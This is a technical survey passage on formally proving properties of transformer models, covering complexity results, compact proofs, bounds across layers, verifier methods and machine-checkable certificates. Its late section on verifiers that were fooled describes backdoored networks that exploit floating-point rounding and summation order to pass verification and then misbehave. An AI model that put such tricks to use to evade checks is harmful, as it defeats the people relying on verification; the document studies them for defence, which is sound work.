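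In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved a higher complexity for a simpler form of attention. Each head, which may be masked, attends only to the position with the highest score, taking the leftmost or rightmost if several are tied. Deciding whether such a model accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the model's size and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time. The result also holds for arithmetic with a fixed number of bits.

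Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this by showing that a transformer of modest size can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the size of the model. The shortest text the model accepts can be about that long. For N = 10, the number has 309 digits. A model could therefore give the same next token for every continuation up to an enormous length and then change its answer, so a proof for up to 25 free tokens doesn't show that the answer stays the same with 26.

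*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports comparable results for state space models, which process text through a running internal state instead of attention.

Theorems of this kind concern the worst case in a class of models, and their proofs use weights designed to encode a puzzle. Trained weights may be much easier to analyse. As Sälzer and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems also do not rule out sound methods that sometimes return "inconclusive", such as Algorithm 1.

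Another option is to verify a simpler program in place of the model. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Earlier theoretical and experimental work had closely linked C-RASP to what transformers can learn. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good automatic checkers. On every benchmark, learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

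Even for C-RASP, it is undecidable whether a program accepts any text, so the checkers can't succeed on every program. A more serious problem for insensitivity is that a proof about a C-RASP program applies to a trained transformer only if the two provably agree on every relevant input. According to Jiang and colleagues, the existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers, and a program learned from examples comes with no proof that it agrees with the transformer.

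### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to prove something about a trained transformer, and how much precision is lost by using less. They trained small models on Max-of-K, a task in which the model must output the largest of K numbers. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part or normalisation. The vocabulary was the numbers from 0 to 63, and K was 4 in the main experiment. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

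Their proofs give a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs. Each proof starts with a general argument, written by hand, that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy. The rest is a record of running that calculation on one model. The calculation makes up almost all of a proof's length, so they measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

They first worked out how the models find the maximum, using *mechanistic interpretability*, which means reverse-engineering an algorithm from trained weights. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The query token and the order of the input hardly matter.

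They turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies, which make different simplifications. A selection shows how cost and precision are related:

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
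| Quadratic for attention scores and the direct path | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 28.3% |

The cubic strategy is so named because its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses the theorem about repeated tokens, so it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. It therefore takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, with a loss of less than five percentage points.

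Checking every combination of three numbers takes cubic time, so the sub-cubic strategies minimise parts of the calculation separately and add up the results. The parts may reach their minimums on different inputs, which makes the bound loose. The averaging trick reduces this looseness by splitting a quantity that barely varies into its average and a small remainder. It keeps the average together with the other terms and bounds only the remainder separately. This doubles the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

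The advantage over brute force grows with K. For K = 20, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic strategy proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

An accuracy bound is a weaker claim than insensitivity because it allows exceptions. A bound of 95.3 per cent leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs unproved. The same trade-off still applies to proofs of insensitivity, since a calculation that uses less compute returns "inconclusive" more often.

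In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with three other interpretability methods, using criteria from the philosophy of science such as accuracy, simplicity and falsifiability. They judged compact proofs promising because the approach takes many of these criteria into account. Their assessment is conceptual and offers no new bounds. It is also not fully independent, since Jaburi contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.

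Gross and colleagues are more cautious about larger models. Their main concern is what they call "structureless errors". The table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is almost entirely a single simple pattern, with the strongest component about 620 times as large as the next. Replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a proof that needs less computation would simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification also causes only a small error, but the bound on the total error has to cover the worst way these errors could combine. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which reduced the proven accuracy to almost nothing.

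In the real model, the errors mostly cancel, but the only way they found to prove this was to multiply out the matrices, the heavy computation they were trying to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Algorithm 1 loses precision similarly when it multiplies Lipschitz constants. With one layer, a program can avoid this loss by computing the products exactly, but each further layer adds more errors that could combine.

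## Extending the proof to many layers

Everything so far has concerned one layer, but large language models have dozens. Stambler and colleagues write that their method extends to deeper models through Lipschitz constants, but that the resulting bounds are "too loose to be useful in practice". They conclude that deeper models need new ideas.

### How bounds grow with depth

When functions run one after another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If each layer of a 12-layer model can magnify a difference by 10, the bound for the whole model is 10¹². A difference of 0.001 at the start could then become a billion at the end. With a margin of 10, the margin rule needs W to be below 5, so the starting difference must be below 5 × 10⁻¹². If that difference equalled the free mass, and free tokens scored no higher than prefix tokens, 30 free tokens would need a prefix of about six trillion tokens.

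A real model is unlikely to magnify differences this much, because the difference leaving each layer would have to point in exactly the direction that the next layer magnifies most.

A bound based on a Lipschitz constant for the whole input also doesn't account for the prefix. The bound is the constant times the largest change at any position, and replacing a free token changes that token's embedding completely, however long the prefix is. The program therefore has to treat positions separately, as Algorithm 1 does, and apply the constants only to the part of the change that reaches the query token.

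Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. A head that works on single numbers shows why. Each token's query, key and value all equal its number, so a score is the product of two tokens' numbers. Suppose the query token is at 0 and two other tokens are at a and −a. All three scores are 0, so each token gets a third of the attention and the output is 0. If the query token moves to a small number h, the other two scores become ha and −ha, attention shifts towards the token at a, and the output becomes about (2a² + 1)h/3. The head magnifies the change by a factor of about 67 if a is 10 and about 6,667 if a is 100, so no single constant works for every a.

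In a real model, layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors, so a constant exists, but it can be large. A *local* constant, which covers only the states that the model can reach, may be much smaller. In the example, the output is so sensitive to the query because the head splits its attention evenly between tokens with very different values. If one token had nearly all the attention, a small change in the query would barely affect the output.

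Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives a bound of this local kind. The absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the gap between the largest and smallest changes in score, regardless of the number of positions. For example, if every score changes by between −0.2 and 0.2, the weights change by at most 0.2 in total.

Developers can also train a model to have small Lipschitz constants, but so far this has greatly reduced accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues kept the constants bounded throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant of at most 10 correctly predicted 21 per cent of tokens in internet text. They had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent.

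### What a causal mask keeps constant

The 2025 model has no attention mask. In a deeper version, the prefix tokens would attend to the continuation, and after one layer every state in the text would depend on the continuation. Models that generate text usually have a *causal mask*, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, so nothing in the prefix can depend on the continuation.

The prefix states are constant at every layer. They start as the embeddings of known tokens, so they are constant at the first layer. If the prefix states entering a layer are constant, their queries, keys and values are too. Each prefix position then mixes only constants, and the feed-forward part handles each position separately, so the states entering the next layer are also constant. The argument works only with ordinary, token-by-token normalisation, so it fails for the formula in the 2025 paper.

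One run over the prefix therefore gives all its keys and values. In a text with 500 prefix tokens, 25 free tokens and a query token, the program needs bounds for only 26 of the 526 positions. For each of these it computes an *enclosure*, a region guaranteed to contain the position's state for every possible continuation.

The first free position doesn't need an enclosure because it attends only to the prefix and itself. Its state at any layer has at most 30,522 possible values, which the program can list by running the model once for each token. The second free position depends on two tokens, which gives about 930 million combinations. The third depends on three tokens, which gives about 28 trillion combinations, too many to list.

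Another advantage of a prefix that repeats a single token is that all its positions have the same state at every layer, because averaging identical values changes nothing, as in the limit theorem. Shifting attention among these positions therefore doesn't change the head's output. A marker at the start of the text, like the one in the 2025 experiment, makes the states differ across positions, because its own state is different and the repeated tokens attend to it by different amounts.

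### Following the states through two layers

The earlier results for ordinary normalisation still apply in the first layer. Ataei shows how to calculate the exact maximum and minimum of a head's output in any one direction when each token can be replaced by any token from a list, such as a word's synonyms. If the list is the whole vocabulary, this calculation is essentially the exact one-head test described above.

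After the first layer, the query token's state has some uncertainty, which is small if the continuation got little attention. The states at the free positions are far more uncertain because each layer adds its output to its input. Each of these states therefore still contains its own token's embedding, and its enclosure has to cover the whole vocabulary.

In the second layer, the prefix keys are constant but the query that multiplies them varies, so the prefix scores can change relative to each other and attention can shift within the prefix.

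Suppose the continuation gets 5 per cent of the attention in the first layer. In one coordinate, the continuation's values lie between −2 and 2 and the fixed tokens' values are 0, so that coordinate of the query token's state, u, can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. In the second layer, half the prefix tokens put the winner ahead of a competitor by 4, and the other half put the competitor ahead by 2. If the two halves get equal attention, the winner leads by 1.

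If the scores are 2u for the tokens that favour the winner and −2u for the others, then at u = −0.1 the favourable half gets 40 per cent of the attention, and the lead shrinks to 0.41. With larger keys that made the scores 5u and −5u, the favourable half would get only 27 per cent, and the competitor would win by 0.39. The next token would then change even though the continuation got no attention in the second layer.

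That change is real, and a sound method must allow for it. But enclosures also allow changes that can't happen, for several reasons:

- All the coordinates of the query token's state depend on the same continuation. If the program stores a separate range for each coordinate, it allows combinations that no continuation produces.
- The score of a free position is now a product of two uncertain vectors, the query and the key, and their extremes may not occur together.
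- One free token affects the query token's state and also its own key and value. The program may combine one token's effect on the query with another token's key.
- The feed-forward part has thousands of units that may or may not be zero, and the program bounds them one at a time.

The third layer starts from these enlarged enclosures and enlarges them further.

Restricting the continuation to reorderings helps less in a deep model. In the first layer, a free token has the same value at every position. In later layers, its value depends on the order, because reordering changes which tokens the mask lets it attend to. The assignment problem then no longer describes the choice of order exactly.

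### How verifiers enclose the states

Most of the tools for extending a proof to many layers come from work on proving that classifiers are robust to small changes in their input. In 2020, Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended *linear bounds* to transformers. For each number the network computes, their method finds one linear function of the input that is never above it and another that is never below it. These bounds are easy to carry through multiplication by a fixed weight matrix, but softmax and products of two computed numbers need approximations.

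For a product xy, let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and u_y − y are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. If both lie between −1 and 1, it is x − y + 1. The method breaks softmax down into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and more products, and bounds each of them.

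In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used *zonotopes*, which track how uncertain numbers vary together by writing each one as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. For example, if x is 1 + 0.1e and y is 2 − 0.1e, where e is a shared unknown, then x + y is exactly 3. Separate ranges for x and y would allow any sum from 2.8 to 3.2. In 2023, Wei, Wu and colleagues gave convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds for softmax, which suit convex optimisation.

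As Ataei points out, none of these methods guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case. Three papers from 2026 tighten the bounds on different parts of attention.

### An exact bound for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one step exactly. Suppose a verifier has found a range for each attention score and a number c_j for how much position j contributes to the margin per unit of attention. The step is to find the lowest attention-weighted average of the c_j that those ranges allow.

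If all the scores but one are fixed, changing the remaining score moves the average in one direction only, or not at all. The minimum can therefore be reached with every score at an end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations for K positions. But the worst case always gives the positions with the lowest c_j their highest scores and the rest their lowest. After sorting the positions by c_j, the program only has to try the K + 1 places to switch from high to low. For 500 positions, it checks 501 combinations instead of about 10¹⁵⁰.

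This fits the second layer of a masked model well, because the prefix values are constants and their c_j are exact. In the example above, give each half of the prefix a raw weight of 50 at u = 0. Let the free tokens have a total raw weight of up to 2 and favour the competitor by at most 10. If the prefix scores can move by 0.2 either way, the worst case gives the favourable half a raw weight of 40.9, the unfavourable half 61.1 and the free tokens 2. The margin is then

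(4 × 40.9 − 2 × 61.1 − 10 × 2) / (40.9 + 61.1 + 2) ≈ 0.2,

so the winner still wins. If the scores can move by 0.5, the margin can be negative.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small image classifiers with one attention layer, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Every pixel could change at once, by up to a fixed share of the range from black to white. They compared it with CROWN, a standard method based on linear bounds:

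| Images and model | Largest pixel change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, with a feed-forward part | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
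| Grey photographs, with a feed-forward part | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows count only images that the model classified correctly. The last two rows count misclassified images as failures and use whichever of the two bounds was better for each image. The models in those two rows classified 71 and 35 per cent of the unchanged images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not have exceeded those rates.

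The gains shrink sharply when the task gets harder or a feed-forward part follows attention. The calculation itself takes 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case on small attention blocks, but the whole verification took 1.13 seconds per image in a full block for digits, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Nearly all of the 1.13 seconds went into finding the ranges that the exact step needs.

No sound method can do better if it uses only the score ranges and the c_j, so any further improvement has to use how the scores depend on each other. In a masked model, all 500 prefix scores in a head come from one query vector, which might have 64 coordinates, so they can't all reach their worst values independently. Separate ranges leave out this dependence, and solving softmax exactly doesn't recover it.

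### Tighter bounds on products

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the linear bounds on products. The method from 2020 always uses the same upper bound for xy, but there is an equally valid one:

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the original upper bound on their product is x − y + 1, and the alternative is −x + y + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, the true product is −1. The original bound gives 3 there, and the alternative gives −1. At x = −1 and y = 1, the product is also −1, but the original bound gives −1 and the alternative gives 3.

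Using the smaller of the two bounds everywhere would be tighter, but the result would no longer be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues write the smaller of the original bound a and the alternative b as a − ReLU(a − b). Verifiers for ordinary networks already have good linear bounds for ReLU, with an adjustable slope α between 0 and 1. Applying them here gives the mixture (1 − α)a + αb. Every such mixture is a valid bound, so the program can choose α separately for each product.

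They tried two ways of choosing the bounds. The simpler one picks one of the two original bounds according to the range of a − b. The slower one adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent, as in training a network, until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

The models classified the sentiment of film and business reviews. They had one, two, three or six layers with 512 hidden units. Liu and colleagues also included TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The standard models used a simplified normalisation that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which removes one source of looseness.

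In each test, one word's embedding could move within a small radius while the other words stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues report the largest radius for which each method found a proof, but not the share of inputs certified. With one layer, the new methods did about as well as the 2020 method. With six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method's with the simple rule, and up to 3.6 times as large with optimised slopes. For TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large.

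These are average times, in seconds, to find the largest radius for film reviews:

| Model | 2020 method | Simple rule | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Optimising the slopes took 65 to 97 times as long as the 2020 method on these models, but the ratio did not grow with depth. The six-layer model took sixteen minutes, which is acceptable for a proof that someone needs only once. Of the three papers, only this one carries bounds through several layers to a model's final answer.

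### Certifying the heads of GPT-2

Ataei's method keeps more of the connections that the other methods lose, but it applies to only one head at a time. It treats the token vectors and attention weights as one list of unknowns and adds a variable for the product of each pair. Constraints on these products link how much attention a token gets to the value it contributes. The result is a *conic program*, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist.

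The main advantage of the conic bound is that its error shrinks faster than the range of outputs it bounds. If the allowed change to the inputs is cut to a tenth, the head's true range of outputs also shrinks to about a tenth. The error of simple interval bounds shrinks by the same factor, so it remains the same fraction of the range. The conic bound's error shrinks to about a hundredth, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small changes.

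Ataei also explains why bounding one operation at a time gives such loose bounds. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, layer normalisation computes the variance of 768 coordinates. If the input vector can move only a fixed total distance, its coordinates can't all move that far at once. Bounding each coordinate's squared change separately allows them all to do so, which overestimates the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes of linear bounds does not remove this excess.

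The test covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every vector that a head read could change, including the query token's, by up to a given percentage of its length. The measure was the gap between the bound and the best example that a search could find, as a share of the range of outputs:

| Allowed change | Median gap | Cases with a gap of at most 10% | Typical factor between a weight's upper and lower bounds |
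|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% | 14 |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% | 190 |

The last column, calculated from Ataei's figures, describes the most uncertain attention weight in each case. With an allowed change of 2 per cent, that weight's upper bound is typically 190 times its lower bound, so the program can determine very little about where the head attends.

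Certified rates are not available here either, because a single head's output does not determine the model's answer. The median time to solve one case was 22 seconds when the head attended to 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. The current program would be impractical at 500 tokens. A masked prefix would make it smaller, because the vectors of constant tokens are known, but their attention weights would still be unknown.

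### From small changes to whole tokens

Replacing a token is a much larger change than any of these papers allows. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 141 per cent of that length, about 70 times the largest change in the table above. Liu and colleagues change the embedding of only one word, and they acknowledge that the region around that embedding may contain few meaningful words. In the image experiments, every token changes, but only slightly.

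Giving one of these verifiers an enclosure of the whole vocabulary at every free position would therefore almost certainly produce an "inconclusive" result, because the first approximations would be extremely loose and each layer would make them looser.

The query token's state suits these methods better, because a long prefix can keep it nearly constant even when every free token changes completely. A program could calculate the first layer's effect exactly from the vocabulary, then use the small-change methods to follow the query token from the second layer onwards. For the free positions, it would need only an upper limit on their scores and a range for their values. No published proof of insensitivity appears to combine the methods this way.

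How small the change must be depends on the model. In GPT-2, attention weights are uncertain by a factor of about 3 when the inputs move by half a per cent. If the value vectors are about as long as the query token's state, keeping that state within half a per cent requires a free mass of at most about 0.25 per cent. With 30 free tokens that score no higher than the prefix tokens, the dilution bound requires a prefix of about 12,000 tokens. Many current models accept a prefix that long, but it covers only the first layer. In every later layer, the prefix again has to outweigh the free positions, whose scores the program can bound less tightly.

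### What to do after an inconclusive run

A sensible first step is to search for a continuation that changes the next token, because finding one would disprove the claim. The program can start from the worst tokens in the first-layer calculation, then replace one token at a time with whichever most reduces the margin. Trying every replacement at 25 positions takes about 763,000 runs. With a causal mask, each run takes little compute because the program can reuse the stored prefix keys and values and compute at most 26 positions.

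If the search fails, the program can split the problem into cases. For example, it can sort the vocabulary into groups of tokens with similar keys and values, and prove the claim for each group at a given position. The enclosures are smaller within a group, so the bounds are tighter. Every case has to succeed with the same next token. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of positions split this way, and 100 groups at each of three positions make a million cases.

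With a causal mask, fixing the first free token makes the prefix one token longer and the continuation one token shorter. Each of the 30,522 resulting cases is an ordinary insensitivity problem.

Ataei instead splits on attention scores, treating the lower and upper halves of a score's range as separate cases. On one prompt, with changes of up to 1 per cent, 24 solver runs per head reduced the median gap between the bound and the best known example from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent of the output range. The gap also depended on which score the program split. On 72 of the heads, it was 1.3 per cent when the program split the score with the best predicted improvement, and 2.9 per cent when it split where the softmax approximation was loosest.

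Splitting can also take a long time without producing an answer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi gave a general splitting program ten minutes for each of 24 small attention problems. It proved 12 and left the rest undecided. Their own method, which doesn't use splitting, proved 15 in a fraction of a second each.

Tightening the bounds is therefore often worth trying before splitting further. The program can record how much each layer and operation adds to the uncertainty, and work on reducing the largest contribution. In one case that Liu and colleagues examined, the 2020 method could not rule out a negative margin. Optimising the slopes steadily raised the lower bound on the margin, which became positive after about 800 steps, completing the proof.

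The user can also settle for a shorter continuation. A proof for ten free tokens does not cover nine, so the program should start at one free token and work upwards until a proof fails. For one or two free tokens, it can check every continuation instead of computing bounds. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and 10,000 model runs a second, this takes three seconds for one free token and 26 hours for two, however many layers the model has. Three free tokens would take 90 years, so proofs from bounds become useful at that length.

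## Making the proof checkable by machine

To accept one of the 2025 proofs, a reader has to trust a derivation done by hand, a program that evaluates it on the model's weights, and the program's arithmetic. The gap in Lemma 4.12 is a good reason to have a machine check more of the proof.

### Three levels of checking

The published proofs rely on bounds that a program calculates in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Stambler and colleagues do not discuss rounding errors. Rounding is unlikely to matter where their bound was hundreds of times smaller than half the margin, but it could change the result in a close case.

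A *checked certificate* is data that the search program writes out so that a short, independent checker can confirm its result. The checker uses exact fractions or *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimals, for example, it stores 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The main reason to use a separate checker is that verifiers are complex programs, optimised for speed, and proving them correct is usually infeasible, while a checker can be simple enough to verify (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

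The checker still does not verify that the formula is correct. If it used the reweighting term as printed in Lemma 4.12, it would confirm the arithmetic and accept an invalid bound.

A *formal proof* includes the derivation. People write it in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel would reject a proof that dropped absolute value signs without justification. People can also use the proof assistant to prove that the certificate checker accepts a certificate only if the claim is true.

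| What could be wrong | Evaluated bound | Checked certificate | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of the bound | Reader trusts it | Reader trusts it | Kernel checks it |
| Program that finds the proof | Reader trusts it | No trust needed | No trust needed |
| Rounding in the proof's own arithmetic | Reader trusts it | Checker allows for it | Checker allows for it |
| Checker | None | Reader trusts it, but it is short | Assistant proves it correct |
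| Kernel of the proof assistant | None | None | Reader trusts it |
| Match between the formulas and the running model | Reader trusts it | Reader trusts it | Reader trusts it |

All three also depend on compilers and hardware. A formal proof whose definition of the model includes rounding can reduce the trust needed in the last row, but someone still has to confirm that the definition matches the software.

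### Why a proof over the real numbers can fail

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

Rounding is enough to break a correct proof about the toy model with output tokens A and B. With four free tokens, the model's smallest margin is 2/25, or 0.08, on the continuation "yyyy". Adding 20 to every value makes the output logits 20.04 for A and 19.96 for B, which leaves the margin unchanged. In bfloat16, both logits round to 20, so the output depends on how the software breaks ties. If ties go to B, the model outputs B after "yyyy" but A after "zzzz", where the logits are 21 and 19, so it is sensitive to the free tokens when run on the computer, even though it is insensitive to them over the real numbers.

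Rounding the final logits can create a tie but can't reverse their ranking. Rounding errors earlier in the calculation can reverse it, and those errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

### Bounding the rounding error

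*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how rounding errors build up in a transformer. It assumes that every basic operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. The constant u is 1/256 in bfloat16, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

For an inner product of d terms, the error is at most

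du / (1 − du) × (sum of the absolute values of the d products).

Suppose the final vector has 512 coordinates of size 1 and the unembedding matrix has entries of size 0.05. For each logit, the absolute values of the products add up to 25.6, so in single precision the logit is off by at most about 0.0008. If every addition used bfloat16, du would be 2, and the formula gives a bound only when du is below 1. Hardware often avoids this problem by multiplying in low precision and adding in higher precision. But storing the final vector in bfloat16 before unembedding can still change a logit by as much as 25.6/256, or 0.1.

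The analysis treats the other operations in the same way:

- Softmax over n positions has a relative error of at most about (n + 3)u. Errors in the attention scores add to this, and matter more when the scores are large.
- Root-mean-square normalisation, which divides by the typical size of the coordinates without subtracting their mean, has a relative error of at most about (d/2 + 3)u.
- Ordinary layer normalisation has no such fixed limit. If a coordinate is very close to the mean, subtracting the mean leaves a tiny number that may consist mostly of rounding error.
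- ReLU adds no rounding error, but the relative-error analysis has to assume that earlier errors do not change the sign of its input.

Their main theorem combines these results for any number of layers. With root-mean-square normalisation, the bound on the relative error grows at least as fast as 9^L, where L is the number of layers. Even if every factor that depends on the weights is set to its minimum of 1, the bound for 12 layers, 500 tokens, vectors of width 768 and 3,072 hidden units is at least 5 × 10⁷ in single precision. The same calculation in double precision gives 0.09.

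Actual errors are usually much smaller. Budzinskiy and colleagues simulated 5,000 random 40-layer transformers with vectors of width 20. The mean error grew roughly exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude below the mean. Errors also grew with the size of the matrix that combines queries and keys, so the researchers suggest computing attention scores and softmax in higher precision.

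The theorem can't directly supply a number for an insensitivity proof because it covers only one head per layer and a single precision throughout, omits rotary encoding and unembedding, and leaves the terms of order u² unspecified. A program can instead use the same step-by-step method with explicit constants to compute an absolute bound, r, on how far any output logit can be from its real-number value. Working with absolute errors also removes the assumption about ReLU, because ReLU never increases the difference between two values.

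The bound r has to hold for every allowed continuation. The computed logits for two continuations then differ by at most W + 2r, because each can be off by r. Putting W + 2r in place of W in the margin rule gives

measured margin > 2W + 4r.

With a margin of 3.0 and a W of 1.4, the proof holds only if r is below 0.05. For logits between 16 and 32, rounding the final results to bfloat16 can by itself raise r to 0.0625, which exceeds that limit. If a method computes the smallest margin directly, as the exact one-head test does, that margin must exceed 2r.

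### Networks that passed verification and then misbehaved

The toy example is contrived, but researchers have produced such failures with published verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a pretrained network that a verifier claimed was robust around certain inputs and efficiently searched for nearby inputs that refuted the claim. They also constructed networks that made another, incomplete verifier give wrong results.

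In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. The attack works only on verifiers that use such a solver, and in a later test it fooled three of eight verifier set-ups.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ran that later test and built backdoors that exploit the deployed network's arithmetic instead. They started from a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, already trained to resist small changes to the image. They added a detector neuron whose inputs are always ones, so it outputs the sum of its weights. With the weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the sum is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so the network can behave differently depending on the precision. One such network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly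 in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision.

Other detectors responded to the order in which numbers were added. With one of them, the network ran on a graphics processor in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, and had 0.11 per cent accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten, using the same weights and images.

They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the precision backdoor. All ten detected the easiest order-based backdoor, six missed a harder one, and all ten missed the hardest, which adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. No rounding occurs in this order, so interval arithmetic gives exactly 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments they tried used an order that triggered this backdoor, but other environments could.

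Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is therefore not enough by itself. Szász and colleagues prove that its bounds contain the real-number result and the floating-point result computed in the same order of operations, but not necessarily the floating-point result computed in another order. They suggest that a practical verifier will have to assume a lot about the environment, such as a known, fixed order, and they mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative.

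A verifier can also use the classical error bound for sums, which holds for every order of addition because no number in a sum of n numbers takes part in more than n − 1 additions. For the hardest backdoor in single precision, the bound allows an error of about 1,026 around the true value of 512. That range includes 0, so a verifier that used this bound would not have certified the network. The bound is looser than one obtained by following a single known order, and it has to be based on the lowest precision that any addition might have.

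These failures came from deliberate attacks. An ordinary trained model is unlikely to contain weights that detect its own arithmetic, so the main danger there is a small margin. If the same person supplies both the proof and the weights, the reader also has to consider backdoors.

### Verifiers that write out their proofs

Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, already produces certificates. A user asks whether any input in some region leads to an unwanted output. If one does, that input is the proof, since anyone can run the network on it and see the output. If none does, Marabou has to show that the constraints encoding the network, the region and the unwanted output contradict each other.

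*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a proof certificate that uses a version of the *Farkas lemma* for linear constraints. Suppose x, y and z lie between 0 and 1, and the network requires x + z = 1.6 and y − z = 0.9. Each equation has solutions on its own, but adding them gives x + y = 2.5, which is impossible because x + y cannot exceed 2. The certificate only has to store the multiplier for each equation, here 1 and 1. A checker can then confirm the contradiction with one addition and one comparison, even if finding the multipliers took a long search.

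ReLU is not linear, so Marabou splits it into a case where the input is negative and a case where it isn't. The proof becomes a tree of cases, with a contradiction at the end of each branch. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added these certificates to Marabou, along with a simple checker. Marabou simplifies each question in a preprocessing step before it starts to record the proof, so an error in that step could result in a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so its rounding errors remain a concern. They recommend writing a precise checker in a functional programming language, where it can be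 proved sound.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, which combines a functional programming language with a theorem prover. The checker reads Marabou's proof trees and uses theorems proved in Imandra to confirm that each contradiction is real.

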